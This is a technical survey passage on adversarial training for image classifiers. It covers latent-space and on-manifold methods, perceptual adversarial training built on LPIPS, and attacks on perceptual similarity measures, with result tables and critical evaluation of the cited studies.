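Rotations and hue shifts are easy to search because each has a formula with a few parameters. Most harmless changes, such as adding fog to a photograph of a street or turning one person's handwritten 8 into another's, have no such formula. A generative model, a neural network trained to produce new examples of some kind of data, can be used instead of a formula.

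Many of these models come with an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a list of numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. A small change to the code usually makes a recognisable change to the picture, such as a different slant to a digit. Training against such changes solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)+\zeta),\ y\big)\Big].$$

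The inner maximisation searches near the image's latent code for the change $\zeta$ whose decoded image has the highest loss. PGD can do this with little adjustment. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the decoder, the attack takes a step in the latent space, and clipping keeps $\zeta$ within the limit $\eta$. The classifier trains on the decoded image while the decoder's weights stay fixed. At test time the classifier receives images directly, unlike in purification defences such as Defense-GAN, so the decoder cannot mask the classifier's gradients against a pixel attack.

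Researchers expect the decoded images to look natural because of the manifold hypothesis. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every way of setting them gives noise. Under the hypothesis, pictures of digits lie on a thin surface within that space, called the data manifold, where a picture can vary in only a few independent ways. A decoder that takes codes of ten numbers can only produce images on a surface of at most ten dimensions, and training moves that surface towards the data manifold. In practice, researchers call an image "on the manifold" if the decoder can produce it, whether or not the decoder's surface matches the data manifold.

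### On-manifold adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program that also serves as the decoder. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (celebrity faces), training a separate decoder for each class with a VAE-GAN. This combines a variational autoencoder, which learns an encoder and a decoder together, with a generative adversarial network, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. The search for adversarial changes to the code took 40 gradient steps and could change each number in the code by up to 0.3.

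Stutz and colleagues first found that ordinary norm-bounded attacks leave the manifold. On the font images, the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Their explanation is that a well-trained network has a low and nearly constant loss along the manifold, so the loss increases fastest in directions that leave it.

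Robustness to on-manifold attacks improved along with ordinary test accuracy as the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so Stutz and colleagues regard misclassifying one as an ordinary generalisation error. Training on such examples raised clean accuracy considerably on the font images, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs matched the data less well. Searching over explicit shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the gain.

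On-manifold training barely changed the success rate of ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. The reason can be seen in a two-pixel image where the first pixel decides the class, positive above 0.5, and the second is background, which is black (0) in every real image. A classifier with the score $s = (x_1 - 0.5) - 10x_2$ classifies every real image correctly. It gives $(0.8,\ 0)$ a score of 0.3, but raising the background pixel by 0.05 lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the predicted class. A decoder trained on real images always makes the background black, so the latent search can only vary $x_1$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the background weight is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in every decoded image, so on-manifold training never corrects that weight.

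On-manifold training does not defend against an attacker who can change pixels freely, but it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that norm-bounded training usually causes. Stutz and colleagues attribute this loss to the noise patterns that the network must learn in addition to its task. On the font images, a network trained this way needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of an ordinary one. Combining the two kinds of training improved clean accuracy but reduced norm-bounded robustness.

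### Changing only the attributes that should not matter

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, search only part of the code. Their method, AdvMix, needs a disentangled code, in which separate parts control separate properties of the image. They used StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. The coarse part of its code, $z_\parallel$, controls properties such as pose, and the fine part, $z_\perp$, mainly controls the colour scheme. AdvMix assumes that the fine part has no bearing on the label and maximises

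$$L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp),\ y\big)$$

over $\tilde z_\perp$, with $z_\parallel$ fixed. The search runs afresh against the current network. For each training image, the program draws up to five random fine styles and takes seven gradient steps around each, and it can stop once the classifier errs. The search doesn't stay near the image's own style, so it combines random sampling over a wide range with a short gradient search around each sample.

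The table shows results for two CelebA attributes. The attack is AdvMix's own search, with ten random styles and 20 steps. "Random styles" means training on randomly drawn fine styles without a search.

| Training | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked | Attribute 3, clean | Attribute 3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 83.52% | 3.31% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% | 81.43% | 52.92% |
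| ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 89.29% | 56.19% | 79.46% | 62.71% |
| Random styles | 90.36% | 23.51% | 84.49% | 3.19% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 85.65% | 69.55% |

AdvMix reduced the smile detector's errors on clean images by 21%. Random styles gave almost none of the benefit here, although random rotations gave much of the benefit of worst-of-ten training on CIFAR-10. Training against pixel noise did much better than random styles, and on the third attribute it came within seven points of AdvMix. Such training does not always transfer to generated changes. *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations* (Li, Jiang and Ma, 2024) reports that norm-bounded training was less effective against GAN-made changes to digits and pictures of industrial defects.

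An experiment with coloured digits suggests that searching for styles works better than sampling them at random when some variations are rare. Gowal and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the help of a StyleGAN that had learned from red, green and blue digits. When the three colours were equally common, random styles gave 88.55% test accuracy and AdvMix's search gave 85.07%. When 99.9% of the digits were red, random styles gave 53.56% and AdvMix 85.00%. Random sampling rarely produced a green or blue digit in that case, whereas AdvMix found them because the classifier got them wrong.

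In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) edit more kinds of attribute. Their method, NaTra, trains an encoder for a pretrained GAN and looks for the directions in latent space along which the generated images vary most. It then moves an image's latent code along directions that change, for example, lighting, hairstyle or head angle.

It is doubtful whether NaTra is adversarial training. The paper states a min-max objective and repeats AdvMix's gradient step, which would mean searching again for the worst case as the network changes. But it also describes the method as fine-tuning a classifier on a set of generated images, chosen because the classifier gets them wrong. Another passage describes drawing the changes at random and widening each image's limit during training until the network makes a mistake. The paper does not make clear which of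 these procedures produced its results.

The difference matters because a fixed set contains the old network's mistakes. Fine-tuning can correct all of them and still leave the new network with other mistakes that nobody has looked for. That would be data augmentation with difficult examples, not adversarial training. The version with growing limits tests the current network, but it picks the changes at random, so it is at best a weak search.

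NaTra's results can't settle the question because they only measure accuracy on unaltered test images. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 8% over norm-bounded adversarial training, but the largest difference in their tables is 2.25 percentage points. On faces, NaTra detected smiles with 86.33% accuracy, compared with 86.12% for a network trained with random noise in the latent code. On age, the network trained with random noise was 1.6 points more accurate than NaTra. The results for a version of NaTra without one component also match Gowal and colleagues' four published AdvMix accuracies to two decimal places, which is unexplained because the attributes and the network differ. Wang and colleagues list AdvMix as a baseline but have no row for it, so the matching row may be mislabelled.

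### Learning the perturbation set from examples

A decoder trained on single images learns what images look like, and the researcher must then work out which changes are harmless. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn the changes themselves, from pairs consisting of an image $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$. Their generator $g$, a conditional variational autoencoder, receives the original image along with the code, so the code only has to describe the alteration. The perturbation set is

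$$S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\},$$

with the code measured relative to a centre and scale that the model predicts for each image. An ordinary ℓ2 version of PGD can search this ball.

Wong and Kolter also propose a test of whether the set covers real variation. For a pair that the model has not trained on, they look for the closest match to the real altered image that the generator can produce:

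$$\min_{\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\,\tilde x\big).$$

They call this the approximation error, and prove that training the autoencoder well enough keeps it small.

On CIFAR-10 they learned a perturbation set from 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation. They tested classifiers at three radii, chosen to include the latent codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the real corruptions. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on three kinds of corruption absent from training, and under latent PGD at the two larger radii.

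| Training | Clean | Unseen corruptions | Latent PGD, radius 3.9 | Latent PGD, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

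The generator accounts for most of the improvement. At radius 3.9, random samples raised accuracy by 26 points over training on the real corrupted images, and the adversarial search added under three more. The search mattered more at radius 10.2, where it added 12 points. On unseen corruptions, the two ways of using the learned set were equally good. (The paper's text understates the real-image baseline at radius 3.9, giving 17.8% where its table has 37.2%.)

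Collecting pairs of images is often impractical because each pair must show the same scene with and without the change. Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas instead use separate collections of images in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Their "model of natural variation" can be a known formula or a network learned from data. According to Wong and Kolter, the learned version is an image-to-image GAN that translates between datasets, for example from one set of conditions to another. Training then searches the model's range for versions of each image on which the classifier performs poorly. The experiments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) cover digits and traffic signs, and some reuse a model of variation learned on one dataset to train classifiers on another. Reuse saves data but relies on the change looking the same in both datasets.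 This line of work aims to improve accuracy on naturally shifted data, which is a different measure from accuracy under the worst change an attacker could find.

### Searching pixels and codes together

Since on-manifold training does not stop pixel attacks, an obvious remedy is to train against both. Wei-An Lin and colleagues did this in 2020 with dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), which trains on norm-bounded and on-manifold adversarial examples. Four of them later worked on a successor, described by Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*. It makes both changes to the same image:

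$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ \|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\ G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta,\ y\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ changes the code, $\delta$ changes the pixels, and each gradient step updates both. The generator $G$ is a normalizing flow, a network built from invertible steps, so $G^{-1}$ recovers the code of any image exactly. The full method, IJSAT, also blends pairs of training images and their labels, then attacks the blended images.

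Exact inversion avoids the reconstruction errors of a GAN. But the flow's code has as many numbers as the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and every possible image has a code, including pure noise. The "manifold" therefore fills the whole pixel space, and only the small size of $\lambda$ keeps the attacked images realistic.

Lau and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10. The elastic attack warps the image, and the JPEG attack alters its compressed form. None of the networks was trained on either attack.

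| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% | 45.16% | 26.71% |
| DMAT | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% | 56.72% | 38.42% |
| Joint attack, GAN | 76.43% | 47.04% | 43.10% | 39.35% | 18.63% |
| Joint attack, flow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% | 59.67% | 28.79% |
| IJSAT | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% | 59.74% | 30.01% |
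| TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% | 54.73% | 32.55% |
| TRADES + joint attack | 82.70% | 54.22% | 49.10% | 58.66% | 32.55% |

Training with the joint attack improves on plain adversarial training under every attack in the table. Doubling the pixel limit to 16/255 gave similar accuracy under AutoAttack but reduced clean accuracy to 68.91%, so a larger limit does not explain the improvement. However, IJSAT is worse than TRADES under AutoAttack, and adding the joint attack to TRADES gains only 0.23 points there. The clearest benefit is against warping.

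DMAT scores almost 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a drop about twice as large as that for plain adversarial training. PGD evidently misses more adversarial examples on the DMAT network than on the plain adversarially trained one. Gradient masking could be the reason, but the results don't show which part of AutoAttack found the extra examples.

Lau and colleagues also tested the claim that on-manifold training helps generalisation. Without pixel changes, IJSAT reached 96.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. The VAE-GAN method of Stutz and colleagues reached only 94.2%, so its benefit on simple images did not extend to CIFAR-10. With a flow but no blending, random changes to the code gave 96.3% and adversarial ones 96.6%. On-manifold training can therefore improve generalisation if the decoder is good enough, but most of the improvement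 doesn't require an adversarial search.

### What the decoder misses or gets wrong

Training can only cover changes that the decoder can produce. Wong and Kolter's generator has an approximation error of 0.005 on the CIFAR-10 corruptions. If that is a mean squared error per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1, the typical discrepancy is about 0.07, or 18/255. This is small for a change such as fog, but it is more than twice the usual ℓ∞ limit. The network may therefore still fail on details that the generator smooths out.

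In their lighting experiment, adversarial training on a learned perturbation set made networks more robust to generated lighting changes but less accurate under real lighting than training on real photographs did. They learned the set from a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in each scene. At the largest radius, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy under latent PGD, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. On real photographs under varied lighting, it gave 41.7%, compared with 45.2% for training on the real photographs.

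DMAT shows the same dependence on the decoder. It raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 77.96% on a version of ImageNet in which every image, including the test images, was a StyleGAN reconstruction. It lowered clean accuracy from 94.69% to 82.77% on CIFAR-10, where it trained on GAN reconstructions but was tested on real images. The datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison between a GAN and a flow in the table above also suggests that poor reconstructions do harm.

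The decoder can also change the correct label, even when the change in latent space is small. Stutz and colleagues require that the original label remain the most probable one for the altered image, and they try to ensure this by giving each class its own decoder. When they used one decoder for all classes, the search crossed class boundaries even after they cut the limit on changes to the code from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on the resulting images gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

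AdvMix relies on the assumption that fine style never affects the label. This is reasonable for smiling, but Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other three attributes because they were sensitive. If one of them depended on colour, as hair colour does, some predictions counted as errors under attack would be correct for the altered image. For one unnamed attribute, the attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model to 0.23%, and without human labels for the altered images, nobody can tell how many of them still matched their original label.

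The decoder can make the search for adversarial examples harder. The gradient has to pass through another deep network, and if the classifier's loss is nearly flat along the manifold, little of that gradient points in a useful direction. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. There may be fewer of them, or the search may miss more. On the reconstructed ImageNet pictures, Lau and colleagues trained with five attack steps and then tested with a 50-step latent attack. IJSAT kept 23.92% accuracy and DMAT 20.53%, compared with 7.23% for plain adversarial training, but both were much more accurate on clean images.

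The studies differ greatly in how far they tested beyond the attack used in training:

| Work | Attacks in latent space | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Training attack, an attack on score differences, transferred examples | The same kinds of attack on pixels |
| Gowal and colleagues | Training attack with more steps and restarts | Clean images |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Clean images |
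| Wong and Kolter | PGD, as in training | Real corruptions and lighting |
| Lau and colleagues | PGD on the code, joint attack | AutoAttack, elastic, JPEG and others |

All the latent-space accuracies quoted here come from gradient searches, which can miss errors. For rotations, a simple random search exposed errors that 200 gradient steps had missed, and sampling random codes would test these defences with similarly little compute. Stutz and colleagues' transferred examples were a weak check, since on two of the datasets their success rate could fall to 10% or less where direct attacks reached 80%. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack changes only pixels, not latent codes. Wong and Kolter also trained networks with randomized smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee over the whole latent ball without relying on a search, though the guarantee covers only what the generator can produce.

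## How does training within a learned measure of visual similarity work?

A defence can also let the attack change pixels freely, without a decoder, and use a learned measure of similarity instead of a norm to limit how different the result looks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) as this measure.

### How LPIPS compares two images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS out of networks trained to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network turns the image into a grid. Every position in the grid has a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each channel, or kind of pattern, that the layer responds to. LPIPS compares two images in five steps:

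1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight.
4. Compute the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' lists.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x')) \big\|_2^2,$$

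where $\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions.

Suppose a layer has four positions, two channels and weights of 1. At one position the activations change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and elsewhere they stay the same. The scaled lists at that position are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared distance between them is 0.08. Averaging over the four positions gives 0.02. If the activations had doubled to (6, 8) instead, the scaled list would still be (0.6, 0.8) and the distance would be 0.

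Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements to set the weights and test the measure. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Without fitted weights, distances based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, agreed with 68.9% of the judgements, compared with 63.2% for the ℓ2 norm. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so AlexNet made up about half the difference between the ℓ2 norm and human agreement. The distortions included blur, noise and errors made by image-processing networks, but no changes designed to fool the measure.

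### The perceptual threat model

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi turned LPIPS into a threat model in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They leave out the channel weights and take the square root of the sum. If $\phi(x)$ is a single long list of all the scaled activations, with each layer divided by $\sqrt{H_l W_l}$, the distance is simply $d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$. In the example above it is √0.02, or about 0.14. PAT is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation set

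$$S(x) = \{\tilde x : d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The set is meant to approximate all the changes people would not notice. This aim is narrower than covering every semantically plausible change, since many of those are easy to notice.

The activations can come from a separate, fixed network such as AlexNet or from the classifier itself. In the second case, called the self-bounded version, the perturbation set changes as training updates the classifier's weights. The classifier could then, in principle, lower its training loss by making its activations more sensitive, so that fewer altered images fall within the limit. Measuring distance with a fixed AlexNet prevents this and gives every classifier in a test the same perturbation set.

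### Two ways to search the set

The boundary of this set depends on a neural network, so clipping cannot project an image onto it. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks to get around this problem. Both search for an image that maximises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct one.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) approximates both the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$, a small change $\delta$ moves the activations by about $J\delta$. The best step of size $\eta$ solves

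$$\max_{\delta}\; (\nabla L)^{\top}\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta,$$

and points in the direction $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L$. The step favours pixels that raise the loss without moving the activations much. Suppose two pixels have the same effect on the loss and act on separate activations, but the first moves its activations four times as far. The step then changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first. Since $J^{\top}J$ has a row for every pixel value, PPGD doesn't invert it but approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large linear systems. After each step it projects the image back into the set.

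The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(\theta,\tilde x,y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit. LPA starts with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten whenever a run of steps ends outside the limit, for up to five runs. It projects only once, at the end, so earlier steps can pass through images outside the limit.

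Either attack can project the image back within the distance limit by bisection or by Newton's method. Bisection moves the image in a straight line towards the original until it is within the limit, which shrinks the whole perturbation evenly. Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance and usually needs two or three steps.

For training, PAT uses a faster variant, Fast-LPA, which makes a single run, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, and doesn't project. In the self-bounded version this takes about twice as many forward passes as PGD and hardly any more backward passes. Some attacked images end up outside the stated limit, and PAT's robustness depends partly on training on them. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT withstood all four test attacks on 21.9% of images when trained without projection and 5.8% when trained with it. Training without projection at a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave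 4.9%.

### Do people notice the changes?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure with about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images. Each pair consisted of a photograph from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and an attacked version. Viewers saw each image for one second, with a quarter of a second between them, and said whether the two were the same. Viewers called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

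Besides PPGD and LPA, the study included ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and a JPEG attack on the compressed form of the image. It also included StAdv, which warps the image smoothly, and ReColorAdv, which applies one colour-changing function to the whole image. The table shows how often viewers judged the pair different at three limits for each attack.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
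| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The correlation between AlexNet-based distance and these percentages was 0.94, higher than for ℓ2 or for any other network tested. It was calculated from each attack's average, across at most 21 attacks, so it doesn't show that the measure predicts what people notice in a single picture. Viewers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's at the same distance limit of 0.5. LPA may use more of the allowed distance, or it may find changes that people see but that barely affect the AlexNet-based distance.

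*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for its ℓ∞ attacks at 8, 16 and 32/255. It treats a low distance as evidence of low measured distortion but does not claim that the change is invisible.

### What PAT gains and loses

The main results are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, with every attack at its medium limit. The last column gives the share of images that a network classified correctly under all five attacks. PAT used none of these attacks in training.

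| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

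Self-bounded PAT does slightly worse than ℓ2 training against the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks. Its lead comes from its results against warping and recolouring attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks people find about equally noticeable can lie at very different ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distances from the original image, so a norm ball would have to be huge to include them all. Their LPIPS distances are much more similar, so one moderate limit covers most of them.

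PAT's disadvantage against training on a single attack type is clearer on CIFAR-10. Self-bounded PAT kept 30.2% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 49.0% for ℓ∞ training, and 34.9% under an ℓ2 attack, compared with 47.8% for ℓ2 training. It withstood all four test attacks on 21.9% of images, almost the same as the 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of those attacks, though that network took four times as long to train. That method required too much computation to run on ImageNet-100, so PAT's large lead there is over weaker competitors.

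PAT with AlexNet reached 27.8% on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%. This network was also trained at a higher effective limit. With a comparable limit, the AlexNet version scored 16.7%, so AlexNet does not necessarily measure similarity better.

On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version of PAT reached 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for training on StAdv itself. Training on StAdv at twice the limit raised accuracy to 76.1%, so PAT's advantage on that attack probably comes from the wider range of changes used in training rather than from anything specific to LPIPS.

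### One network, from 2% to 54%

The self-bounded ImageNet-100 network's results under PPGD and LPA vary widely with the network used to measure distance and the attack's projection method. The distance limit is 0.25 when measured with the classifier's own activations and 0.5 when measured with AlexNet's, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large.

| Attack | Network measuring distance | Accuracy, bisection | Accuracy, Newton |
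|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

(The main results give 29.2% for PPGD with AlexNet, a trivial difference. The appendix names both projections as the one used throughout, but the published 2.4% under LPA matches Newton's method.)

With AlexNet measuring the distance, PPGD and LPA search the same perturbation set, so PPGD could have found any allowed image that LPA finds. Accuracy is 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA, which means PPGD missed adversarial examples on at least 26.8% of the test images. PPGD's linear approximation is accurate only for small steps, and it has to return to the set after each one. LPA also searches longer, since it can repeat its 40 steps five times. Replacing bisection with Newton's method in PPGD's projection lowers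 accuracy under PPGD by 16.5 points without changing the set.

The gap between the two LPA results, 40 to 54% with the classifier's own activations and 2 to 4% with AlexNet's, could instead arise because the perturbation sets differ, in which case both results could be close to the truth. The classifier computes its scores from the last of the activations used in its own distance, so limiting the change in those activations also limits the change in the scores. An attack bounded by AlexNet can change the classifier's activations drastically as long as AlexNet's stay nearly the same. Choosing limits that match on average doesn't remove this difference. Still, changing the projection alone moves the self-bounded result by 14 points, so the 53.8% is at least that much too high.

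If attacks must be invisible to count, noticeable changes explain roughly half the accuracy gap between LPA and PPGD. This estimate uses a rough correction from the perceptibility study and assumes that the study's averages apply to these images. The network correctly labels 72.6% of unaltered images but only 2.4% after LPA. Viewers noticed LPA's changes 27% of the time, and counting that share of its successful attacks as failures raises accuracy to about 21%. The same correction for PPGD, at 9%, gives about 33%. A change that viewers can spot in a quick comparison usually leaves the object recognisable, though the study didn't ask them to name it. It would also be inconsistent to discard LPA's images and keep those from ReColorAdv, which viewers noticed 42% of the time.

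These results don't show that PAT masks gradients, since LPA uses the network's gradients to find an adversarial example for almost every image. PPGD is also much weaker than LPA against the ℓ2-trained network, which scores 22.0% under PPGD and 0.5% under LPA, although LPIPS played no part in its training. The weakness therefore seems to come from PPGD rather than from anything PAT did to the gradients. The self-bounded results are less certain, because Laidlaw and colleagues report no gradient-free attack within the LPIPS limit. Such an attack could lower the 39.6% figure substantially, but the 2.4% figure only slightly.

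The LPA results also show that PAT does not achieve its own objective. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version was trained at a limit of 1 but kept only 9.8% accuracy under LPA at a limit of 0.5. It is more robust to warping and recolouring than networks from norm-bounded training, at least against the attacks used, but it is still easy to fool within the set of perturbations it was trained on.

### Attacking activations without an image

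Much of the work in PPGD and LPA goes into finding an image whose activations stay within the limit. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, drop that requirement. Suppose the distance uses one layer, with activations $\phi(x)$, and $h$ is the rest of the network. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), solves

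$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $\tilde\delta$ changes the activations directly. With several layers, each gets its own change and its own limit. Every allowed image corresponds to some allowed $\tilde\delta$, but many values of $\tilde\delta$ correspond to no image, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the original one. Projection is now trivial, because the set is an ordinary ℓ2 ball.

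RLAT takes a single gradient step per image. On CIFAR-10 it trained in 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for PAT and 1.3 for norm-bounded training. It was also more robust than PAT under LPA, but Kireev and colleagues had tuned both methods for accuracy on random corruptions such as blur and fog, which favours much smaller perturbation limits than PAT normally uses. On those corruptions, ordinary training reached 74.6% accuracy, PAT 80.6%, ℓ2 training 83.4% and RLAT 84.1%, so most of RLAT's gain over ordinary training did not require a perceptual distance.

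Laidlaw and colleagues found that PAT made ImageNet-100 networks more robust to random corruptions, using a score that subtracts each network's errors on clean images. Kireev and colleagues also measured plain accuracy on corrupted images, which was 45.2% for a PAT network and 47.5% for an ordinary one. PAT networks lose less accuracy when images are corrupted, but they are less accurate on clean images to begin with.

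### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. A harmless change may produce a large distance and fall outside the perturbation set, or an obvious change may produce a small distance and fall inside it.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first problem by using PGD to increase the LPIPS distance between ImageNet-100 images and their altered versions, within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13/255). Nearly every distance exceeded 0.5. *RAID*'s attacks, which target detectors and not LPIPS, produce an average LPIPS distance of only 0.40 even at 32/255. Ghazanfari and colleagues treat 0.5 as the point where people see a difference, but viewers in the perceptibility study still judged most pairs at that limit to be the same. Even so, the result means that an LPIPS ball can leave out small pixel changes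 that an ℓ∞ ball includes. This may be one reason PAT is weaker than ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also found these measures easy to attack. It used cases where a measure and people agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. For several measures, PGD reversed the ranking in 93% to 100% of these cases while changing almost no pixel by more than 0.03.

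An early remedy, *E-LPIPS* (2019), averages LPIPS over random transformations of the images. R-LPIPS instead applies adversarial training to the measure, keeping AlexNet fixed and retraining the channel weights to match human judgements even when PGD has altered one of the images. The improvement was modest. On distortions produced by neural networks, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on one image lowered LPIPS's agreement with human judgements from 83.5% to 70.0%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%.

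Ghazanfari and colleagues then ran LPA against PAT networks with R-LPIPS as the distance. The AlexNet version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. They present this as a stronger attack, but it also searches a different set of images. R-LPIPS assigns much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same small pixel changes, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger pixel changes. They call the resulting changes invisible based on sample images, but did not test this with viewers.

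### Measures that resist attack

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee of robustness. They first attacked DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three large image networks. On the NIGHTS dataset, where people chose which of two images was more like a third, DreamSim's choices matched people's 96.2% of the time. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 to the third image cut this to 46.3%, and one of size 2 cut it to 0.9%.

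LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never move further than its input does. With outputs scaled to length 1, this guarantees

$$|d(x_1,x_2) - d(x_1+\delta,x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2,$$

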